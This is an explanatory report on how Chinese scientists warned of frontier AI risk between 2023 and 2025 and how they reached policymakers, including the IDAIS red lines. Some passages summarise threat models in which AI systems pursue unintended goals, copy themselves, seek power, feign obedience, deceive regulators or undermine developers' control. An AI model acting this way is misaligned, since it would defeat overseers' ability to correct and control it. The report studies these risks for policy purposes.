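# Chinese scientists' access to policymaking on frontier AI risk, 2023–2025

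## What does "AI safety" mean in Chinese policy, and who makes that policy?

Between 2023 and 2025, several of China's most senior computer scientists and policy scholars warned publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and some of them signed joint statements with Western colleagues. Over the same years, the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government began to write about AI safety in their documents and, in a few places, about people losing control of AI. The connection between the two developments is hard to establish because outsiders see little of how Chinese officials reach decisions, and because the Chinese term for "AI safety" covers many things that a Western reader would not call AI safety.

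The warnings concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier AI risk is large-scale harm from these systems. People might misuse them to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or might lose control of them, so that a system acts against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. The Bletchley Declaration, which China, the United States, Britain and others signed in November 2023, makes the same distinction, referring to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes this passage alongside Chinese and American statements on the subject. AI researchers in China and elsewhere disagree about how likely these dangers are and how soon they might arrive.

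### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, cautioned in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that this makes it harder to distinguish extreme risks from a much wider set of concerns. A phrase translated as "AI safety" may refer to censoring a chatbot's answers, protecting a network from intruders, or keeping a powerful system under human control. Sheehan translates ambiguous uses as "safety/security". Xi Jinping, for example, said in 2018 that China must ensure AI is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan concluded from the context that leaders who used this phrase mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, although "controllable" can sound like a reference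 to humans losing control of AI.

In early 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document whose basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services cover both political content and model capabilities. In the extracts that Wasil and Durgin translated, the listed dangers include content that incites the subversion of state power or damages national unity, and providers must suspend any user who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers must also treat with caution any model that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. Readers can tell which kind of *anquan* is at stake from the remedy, since suspending an account restricts speech but would not stop a model from copying itself.

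The second example comes from September 2026, when the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for an "AI security supervision platform". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that his article dealt with hostile forces spreading political rumours, automated hacking, and foreign spies collecting Chinese data. The stated threat was to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". This context suggests that he meant state security in the ordinary sense, though the phrase alone could describe a plan to test frontier models, and AI-enabled cyberattack is also a frontier risk. Two months earlier, Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported another usage, a state-led "safety" benchmark aimed at data leaks and at hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

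Some observers think Western readers have interpreted *anquan* too generously. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined the standards for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Colville also asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two replied only with stock praise for the government's cultural policy. This is good evidence of what Chinese regulators enforce most energetically as *anquan*, but officials have also used the word for frontier risk, as in the 2024 passage on deception and self-replication.

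### Who decides

The party holds real power over AI policy and directs state bodies through reporting lines or through party committees inside them, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 map of the system. General Secretary Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership, are at the top. Party commissions beneath them steer whole fields, such as cyberspace or science.

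Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argued that people below Xi worked out the details of the AI rules written up to that point, although Xi sets the direction and no official will contradict his stated wishes. State media had not described Xi as directing the rules, though they often describe him that way in other areas, and the rules lacked the uncompromising character of policies he ran personally, such as the zero-COVID lockdowns.

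The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, issues the large development plans. These include the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. The State Council has left almost all regulation to the bodies below it.

The most important of these is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which has drafted and enforced most of the binding rules on AI. Its first concern has always been online content. It is also the office of a party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose chair is Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. The China Media Project instead places the CAC under the party's Propaganda Department. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile because the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of that department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap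 for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. According to Sheehan, the CAC and the bodies under it, including TC260, have widened their attention since about 2024 beyond content to cyberattacks, AI agents and extreme risks.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state's economic planner. ChatGPT's debut in late 2022 alarmed Chinese leaders about the gap with the United States, and they apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this role, and Sheehan could not confirm how it works. The role is visible in key AI regulations, which since mid-2023 have listed the NDRC second among the issuing bodies.

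The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's rules. It also does much of the technical work behind them, partly through its think tank and testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, helps test AI for cyber vulnerabilities and is much less visible.

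The Ministry of Science and Technology probably led the writing of the 2017 plan, and its expert committee issued the first national principles on AI ethics. In 2023 Sheehan thought its standing might rise as regulators turned from online content to the underlying technology. That year the party made the ministry the office of a new Central Science and Technology Commission. This brought it closer to the top leadership, which it now advises more directly, but its role in domestic regulation shrank. Mandatory ethics reviews for AI research had been the science ministry's project, yet in the draft rule, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the industry ministry is listed first among the issuing bodies and the science ministry fourth. Scientists know the science ministry best, so these changes both help and hurt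 them.

According to the Asia Society analysis, there is a gap between expertise and authority across the system. Chinese technical institutes can assess models but cannot set national security priorities, and the bodies with power over security or industry do not specialise in evaluating frontier models. An expert worried about loss of control can therefore warn many organisations, but few of them could act alone.

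### Which documents carry weight

Du (2020) divides Chinese legal texts into four levels, from highest to lowest: the constitution; laws; State Council regulations and their equivalents; and local legislation and the rules of individual ministries. Party decisions are outside this hierarchy but politically outrank most of it. By long convention, a text that a party committee has approved also carries more authority than one leader's remarks. A large body of standards and advice ranks below the legal texts. The table gives a rough political ranking, with examples from AI policy.

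| Document | Issuer | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | Party leadership | Not a law, but officials must act on it | Third Plenum decision, the party's reform programme of July 2024 |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Data Security Law; China has no general AI law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding | The main AI rules sit one level lower |
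| Ministry rule | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Binding | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and generative AI (2023) |
| National standard | Standardization Administration | Mandatory if marked GB, voluntary if marked GB/T | Security requirements for generative AI services |
| Technical document or framework | TC260 | Voluntary | The 2024 requirements described above |
| Ethical norms | Ministry expert committee | Advisory | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (2021) |
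| Think-tank report or scholars' draft law | Institutes and universities | None | Draft AI law from the China University of Political Science and Law |

A party text can lead to binding rules. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued the first party policy document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC and its partner ministries issued a rule on recommendation algorithms within about a year and one on deepfakes within two. But Sheehan found in a 2023 study that the CAC had itself worked to bring its favoured issues to the Central Committee, and then wrote the rules once the leadership had approved the issues.

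Lower-ranking documents also matter more than their formal status suggests. TC260's technical documents often serve as a stopgap or first draft for a national standard (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, 2024). Governments can later write a voluntary standard into regulation (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *China's approach to AI standardisation*, 2024). Chinese regulators often skip that step and use the voluntary standard to judge whether a company has obeyed a binding law, according to China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification*. This practice has become more important since China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda. Scholars' draft laws, by contrast, have no legal effect (Legal 500, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*), although foreign commentators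 often cite them as signs of what is coming.

### Experts and their influence

American debates on AI policy often revolve around technology executives, but Sheehan argued in 2024 that senior academics tend to have the stronger voice in China. They fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them as policy develops, while business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. The CAC often brings in scholars from think tanks attached to other ministries when it drafts a rule. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) permits something similar for higher-level legislation, as the drafters of a specialised law may invite experts to take part or hand the drafting to a research institution. Executives also have reason to be cautious, since Xi cancelled the stock-market flotation of the finance company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of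 Alibaba, criticised the government, and this probably still influences them.

Companies still have some influence. Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfakes" in the eventual regulation. TC260's 2024 document allowed developers to build services on another company's model only if that model was registered with the authorities. The committee left this condition out of the draft national standard a few months later, after objections from industry and many experts. Companies seem to have the most influence over wording and the cost of compliance. Sheehan's claim holds better for the earlier stage, when officials are still working out what the problem is.

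Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, defined an *epistemic community* as a network of recognised professionals who share values, an account of what causes a problem, tests of valid knowledge and a policy aim. He expected governments to rely on such networks when technical uncertainty was high, but within limits set by national and international power. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that later research had mostly confined the idea to groups of scientists and to single case studies.

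Judging whether Chinese scientists had this kind of influence requires separate evidence of access, uptake and effect. *Access* means officials hear an expert, through a post, a briefing, a meeting or a commissioned text. *Uptake* means the expert's concern or wording appears in an official document. *Effect* means a change in binding rules, budgets, institutions or company conduct.

Access does not prove uptake, because officials hear many advisers and may invite a famous scientist for the prestige alone. Even when policy reflects an adviser's ideas, the adviser may not be the reason. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) found that Chinese academics, companies and state media closely followed foreign debates on AI and adapted ideas from them, so a phrase about human control could have come from London as easily as from a professor in Beijing. Official wording can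 also go years without effect. The science ministry's expert committee wrote in September 2021 that AI must always be under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 contained nearly the same words, which shows uptake at the highest level, but both texts were statements of principle and neither bound any developer.

Researchers can also influence policy without apparent access to policymakers. Chinese sociologists had studied how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous schedules. A magazine article based on their work caused a public outcry in 2020, and the binding rule on recommendation algorithms, signed at the end of 2021, required companies to protect these workers' pay and rest. Sheehan describes the research reaching regulators through public anger and mentions no private briefing.

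## Which senior Chinese figures warned of extreme AI risk, and what did they sign?

A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A few of them raised the subject in public around 2020, and Sheehan found that the discussion grew quickly in the first half of 2023, after ChatGPT's debut. The five people who matter most for what followed are the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, the policy scholar Xue Lan, and the former diplomat Fu Ying.

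### The five best-known signatories

Yao has the greatest scientific reputation of the five. A native of China, he spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. In 2004 he returned to become a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he set up the "Yao Class", a highly selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Sheehan considers him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Yao touched on AI safety in talks from about 2020, and spoke about it more often and more urgently from 2023. In July 2024, at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a state-backed annual gathering in Shanghai, he argued that researchers urgently needed to shift their effort towards safety.

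Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He is the only one of the five who has run a large technology company.

Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and writes about AI ethics. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he signed an open letter in 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng defines red lines more broadly than most. In his lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he proposed them for people as well as machines, including a rule against giving up meaningful human control. He also asked whether human control might itself cause a catastrophe.

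Xue Lan, who publishes in English as Lan Xue, is one of China's most influential scholars of technology policy and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He was still warning of extreme AI risk in April 2026, when he and Zeng spoke at a public meeting on AI's existential risks that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua University (2026) described the event as a joint warning by Chinese and American scholars.

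The Carnegie Endowment identifies Fu Ying as a former vice minister of foreign affairs. She signed three joint statements, but her own views on extreme risk are the hardest to determine, because her signatures show only that she accepted the texts, not which parts she would have written herself.

### An extinction warning and a demand for money

The first joint statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, is one sentence long. The signatories urged governments and others to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, an American non-profit, kept the text short to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns. More than 370 experts and executives had signed when TechNode published *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). The three Chinese researchers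 were Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. Fuller versions of the center's list also include Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance.

The sentence committed its signatories to little, since it contains no policy and no account of how AI could cause extinction. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an October 2023 preprint by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, contains both. Bengio and Hinton are Turing Award winners who helped develop deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Four of the revised paper's 25 authors worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, then at East China University of Political Science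 and Law. The University of Oxford (2024) counted Xue and Gao among the leading legal scholars and social scientists working on AI.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that AI systems may come to pursue goals nobody intended, because developers train them with a reward signal that only roughly captures what they want and data that cannot cover every situation. A capable system with such goals could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers or plant weaknesses in the software it writes, and humans might then find it hard to intervene. Humans could also lose control more slowly, if companies, governments and armies voluntarily hand over decisions because checking an AI's work is expensive and their rivals have stopped doing it. The paper warns that such uncontrolled progress could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". It gives no probability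 for this outcome and acknowledges that nobody knows how long the capabilities AI still lacks will take to arrive.

The paper's best-known demand is that major technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. For comparison, it cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications deal with safety. In the *Science* version, safety and ethical use covers a wide range of work, from testing models for dangerous capabilities to reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations. A company could therefore raise its figure considerably without doing anything about loss of control.

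The paper also called for governments to require registration of frontier systems, protect whistleblowers, and give outside auditors access from the start of development. Developers would have to submit *safety cases*, structured arguments with evidence that a system keeps risk within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers already do. The preprint called for governments to be ready to pause the development of exceptionally capable systems, and the *Science* version strengthened this to halting both development and deployment.

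A week after *Science* published the paper, Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management posted a full Chinese translation, *人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理* (2024), so Chinese readers could see what their colleagues had signed. This is evidence against the suspicion that Chinese academics kept such warnings for foreign audiences.

### The first two dialogues and the five red lines

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They convened the first in October 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The aim was to prevent worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction", according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) by FAR.AI, a non-profit that organised the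 meeting.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, includes the full text and lists the signatories. Four of the 19 worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a state-backed research lab. Zhang Ya-Qin called it "crucial for governments and AI corporations to invest heavily" in frontier safety research.

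The signatories asked governments to require the registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres, and to require independent audits of developers. They again called for a third of research spending to go to safety, this time as a minimum for leading developers, and wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion. They also wanted clear red lines, but did not specify what these should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show regulators in advance that their systems would not cross the red lines.

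The Chinese text is firmer than the English in at least two places. The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" in the English version, but that it will (将) in the Chinese. In English, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that a system will not cross a red line, while in Chinese they must prove this to get the regulators' approval. A translator may have made these choices without much thought, but nobody toned down the warning for Chinese readers.

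The second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, produced the missing red lines. BAAI hosted it with the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Thirteen Chinese figures signed the statement, more than half of the signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The four who had signed at Oxford signed again, and Xue Lan and Fu Ying joined them. So did Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI and Yang Yaodong of Peking University. The other four came from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security firm RealAI; and the investor Tian Suning.

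IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. Power seeking. No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
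3. Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception. No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

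The rule on deception protects the other rules, because regulators learn little from testing a model that can hide its abilities. The rules on replication and cyberattack are much stricter than the rule on power seeking, because a system breaks them as soon as it has the ability, even if it never uses it, whereas it breaks the power-seeking rule only when it acts. The replication rule is also awkward to apply to ordinary engineering, since developers already use AI to write code for new AI systems and the text does not specify how much human involvement is enough. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are given no thresholds. The signatories recognised the problem and asked for methods of testing the red lines before any system came close to crossing them.

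Under their ambitious enforcement plan, governments would register models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability, and developers would have to prove that their systems were safe. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard. Endorsing this was bold for the Chinese signatories, because it would let outsiders judge Chinese regulation. They also repeated the call for a third of research budgets to go to safety.

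### From future danger to observed behaviour

At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the signatories worked out how governments might enforce the red lines. They wanted an international body of national safety authorities to ensure that each country adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration and *tripwires* (warning signs agreed in advance). Nathan Gardels published their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. He edits *Noema*, a magazine linked to the institute that co-hosted the meeting.

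Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. Models below an "early-warning threshold" would need only limited testing. Developers would have to submit a safety case for models above it, and governments could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or deployment. Monitoring would continue after release, partly because systems may behave unpredictably when they interact with one another.

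The signatories also proposed global funds for research on safety and verification, meaning ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI. They said these funds should "eventually" equal a third of spending on AI research and development. This long-run target for independent funds replaced an earlier demand on each company's budget. It was easier to sign than that demand, but much harder to enforce.

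Seven of the Beijing signatories from China signed again in Venice: Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan and Yang Yaodong. Four others joined them: He Tianxing of Tsinghua, Tang Jie of Tsinghua and Zhipu AI, and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhang Ya-Qin's name is missing from the Venice list, but his IDAIS profile on FAR.AI's website marks him as a signatory. He probably did sign, since he took part in the meeting and a notice on his institute's website, *Western and Chinese scientists* (Tsinghua University, 2024), publicised the statement.

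The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on deception. The signatories wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to make developers carry out rigorous safety tests and monitor their systems before and after release. They also wanted research into systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards.

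Fifteen Chinese figures signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tian Tian, He Tianxing and Lu Chaochao had each signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement. New signatories included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the model developer StepFun. Gao Qiqi, by then at Fudan University, also signed, as did his colleague Pan Xudong. The others were Xu Wei of Tsinghua, Fu Jie of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Neither Zeng Yi nor Zhou Bowen is on the list, although Zhou attended and his Shanghai AI Laboratory was one of the hosts.

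The Shanghai statement was the first in which the group said that existing systems were already working against their developers' controls, a claim they supported with examples and case studies. In the October 2023 preprint, Bengio and colleagues had written that some failures, such as an AI feigning obedience, were known "only in theoretical models". By May 2024, in *Science*, they had changed this to "only in theory or lab experiments". The Oxford signatories had warned that "future AI systems may escape human control altogether", and in Venice the group wrote that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time". Resisting control in some cases is not the same as escaping it, and the Shanghai signatories still placed the largest dangers in the future.

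The fifth dialogue met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin again signed its declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The main subject was now deliberate misuse by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The signatories warned that, on current trends, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that some damage was already likely. They said biological misuse was "not far behind". Loss of control, which had been prominent in Shanghai, appears near the end of the declaration as one of the risks still ahead.

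The London requests were also more specific. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They asked developers to give defenders early access to the most dangerous models and to check the identity of other users. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, they wanted developers to filter the most hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data. They also called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

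The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Nobody would have chosen that difference for political reasons, so the firmer Chinese wording of 2023 may also have been an accident.

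### Disagreement among Chinese experts

The joint statements make Chinese expert opinion look more settled than it was. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who directs a major AI lab, co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans across most kinds of mental work. He and his co-authors described how an AGI might repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence, and wrote that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". But at WAIC in July 2024, where Yao called for an urgent shift towards safety, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

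Gao may not have changed his mind, since a danger can be both grave and distant. But his view of the timing weakens the case for immediately spending a third of research budgets on safety. Developments since then have not supported a distant date. In April 2026, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks.

Huang Tiejun of BAAI was another of the 2021 paper's seven authors. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits the paper as one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI but finds it confused. For example, the paper proposes evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give an AGI human values. In the next paragraph, it calls the method extremely difficult and concludes that only a full simulation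 of the human brain would work.

Huang's position has shifted. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about a "superbrain" that would be less narrow-minded than people, though he admitted that it might be a devil. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that one should not blunt a spear for being too sharp but should build stronger shields. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. According to Logogram, BAAI has not produced much safety research. Huang usually estimates that AGI will arrive around 2045.

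Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a rule he calls the "AI-45° Law". It holds that progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of capability against safety, so that each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. The rule does not require anyone to slow down as long as safety keeps up. However, neither axis has an agreed unit, so nobody can tell whether a lab is on the line. The one-third budget demand also has loopholes, but accountants could check whether it was met.

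Zhou and his co-authors have also sorted safety methods into three layers. The most basic layer makes a model roughly well-behaved, the next lets people intervene in how it works, and the highest has the model reflect on its own conduct. Logogram judges that this points to useful areas of research but is not a plan. It is also sceptical of SafeWork-R1, which Zhou's lab presents as safe by design, because the model's training does not obviously differ from standard methods. But Logogram credits the lab with some of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities.

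Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China who heads Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has mostly worried about the risks of current AI. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" of much cruder ones. By this he meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain. He saw deepfake fraud as a serious risk but dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. That dismissal looks much weaker now, since by 2026 the London signatories were reporting that frontier systems outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

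Zhang Bo has said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves and should restrict such machines. But he thinks an intelligent machine needs some freedom, so people cannot have both a fully intelligent machine and full control over it. He did not sign any of the IDAIS statements of 2023–2025. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells products for securing AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks. Tian Tian, the company's chief executive, signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements.

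All these statements warrant some caution, because prominent people in China rarely contradict party policy in public. Logogram argues that experts still have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet settled on a view. It also suggests that some may talk about safety partly to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists. But most of the remarks by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo come from Chinese-language talks and articles that nobody promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant mainly to impress foreigners.

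### The size of the signing group

The table shows which of the five best-known figures signed each statement up to 2025. The May 2023 column covers those who had signed when the statement was published.

| | Extinction sentence, May 2023 | *Managing extreme AI risks*, 2023–24 | Oxford, Oct 2023 | Beijing, Mar 2024 | Venice, Sept 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
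| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Records conflict | Yes |
| Xue Lan | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fu Ying | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All Chinese signatories | 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 11 or 12 | 15 |

Only 25 people from China signed at least one of the four IDAIS statements, and 14 of them signed just one. A handful of others signed the extinction sentence. Six of the 25 hold posts at Tsinghua, and two of them, Xu Wei and He Tianxing, work in institutes that Yao leads. Another three are at BAAI and three at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The same few people kept signing, so the statements are better evidence of their persistence than of a spreading consensus among Chinese scientists.

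The Chinese signatories became more varied. All four in Oxford were computer scientists, while those in Shanghai included staff of a ministry think tank and the co-founder of a company that builds large models. But nobody from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, three of China's most important AI developers, signed any of the four documents. Sheehan noticed a similar gap in 2024, when university groups were producing much of China's technical research on frontier safety and the leading companies were publishing relatively little.

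## How did these experts reach policymakers?

The scientists and scholars who warned about frontier AI had more direct ways to reach officials than signing international statements, and most of these predated the warnings. Some sat on government committees or worked in ministry-run institutes. A few gave lectures to the leadership, met officials privately, or took part in talks with foreigners. Outsiders can often confirm that such a contact happened, but seldom that anyone used it to discuss frontier risk.

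Academics are among the main channels for policy ideas in China, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). But academics are not independent of the state, since university presidents are generally party officials and universities keep their research in line with national goals.

Xue Lan gave one reason why officials need such advisers when he spoke in March 2024 at the China Development Forum, an annual conference that the State Council's research centre hosts in Beijing. His research had found that companies did not know what worried the government most, and that the government did not know what risks the technology might bring. China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（小组讨论二）* (2024) records that he called this "common ignorance" (共同无知). He added that misusing AI takes far fewer resources than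 guarding against misuse.

The forum itself gave experts access to policymakers. Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the same panel, which a deputy director of the State Council's research centre chaired. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave a keynote at the same symposium, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（主题发言一）* (2024). He spoke mostly about innovation and applying AI in the economy.

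### Seats on official committees

Standing posts are the easiest route to document. Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which in 2021 issued ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. Besides offering opinions, a committee chair helps shape a text that carries a ministry's authority.

Singer and colleagues also describe Xue as an important external adviser to the State Council, but don't name a formal post. His reputation and his position as committee chair make this credible. But nobody can trace a particular decision to his advice to the Council, or show that he used the advisory role to raise the issue of loss of control. His institute at Tsinghua also makes recommendations on domestic AI governance, and he led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that treats AI safety as a global public good.

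Zeng Yi sits on the same national governance committee. He listed his membership under an article he wrote for the state-run *Global Times* in June 2023, within days of signing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. The article, reposted as Zeng (2023), *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, warned of catastrophe and ran under a headline calling for urgent global regulation "to ensure future human safety". Zeng still held his committee seat in 2025, according to Singer and colleagues.

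The science ministry's loss of regulatory work after 2023 probably made these seats less valuable, just as some of their holders were issuing their strongest warnings. The ministry also became closer to the top leadership, which may have partly offset this.

Zeng also served on the United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI. So did Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the scholars' draft AI laws, according to a talk by Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI (*AI Policy in China*, 2024). The body advised the UN, not the Chinese government, so it gave its members standing in Beijing more than direct access to officials there. Zeng had a more direct opportunity when he briefed the UN Security Council and warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. China is a permanent member of the council, so its diplomats had reason to listen to a scientist from their own country.

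Not every expert with good access to policymakers was urgently concerned about AI risk. In 2018 Gao Wen belonged to the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which the government had just formed to help carry out its 2017 development plan. The committee's job was to build up Chinese AI, and Gao was closer to national planning than most of the scientists who later signed the IDAIS statements of 2023–2025. He signed none of them, and by 2024 he was describing human-level AI as a distant possibility.

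### Lectures to the Politburo

At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures to the party's two dozen top leaders. Under Xi, the sessions have been held roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting. The leaders sit around a large oval table, with the lecturer at one end facing the general secretary at the other. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) gives the usual timetable as 80 minutes of lecturing, 30 minutes of questions and discussion, and 10 minutes of closing remarks by the general secretary.

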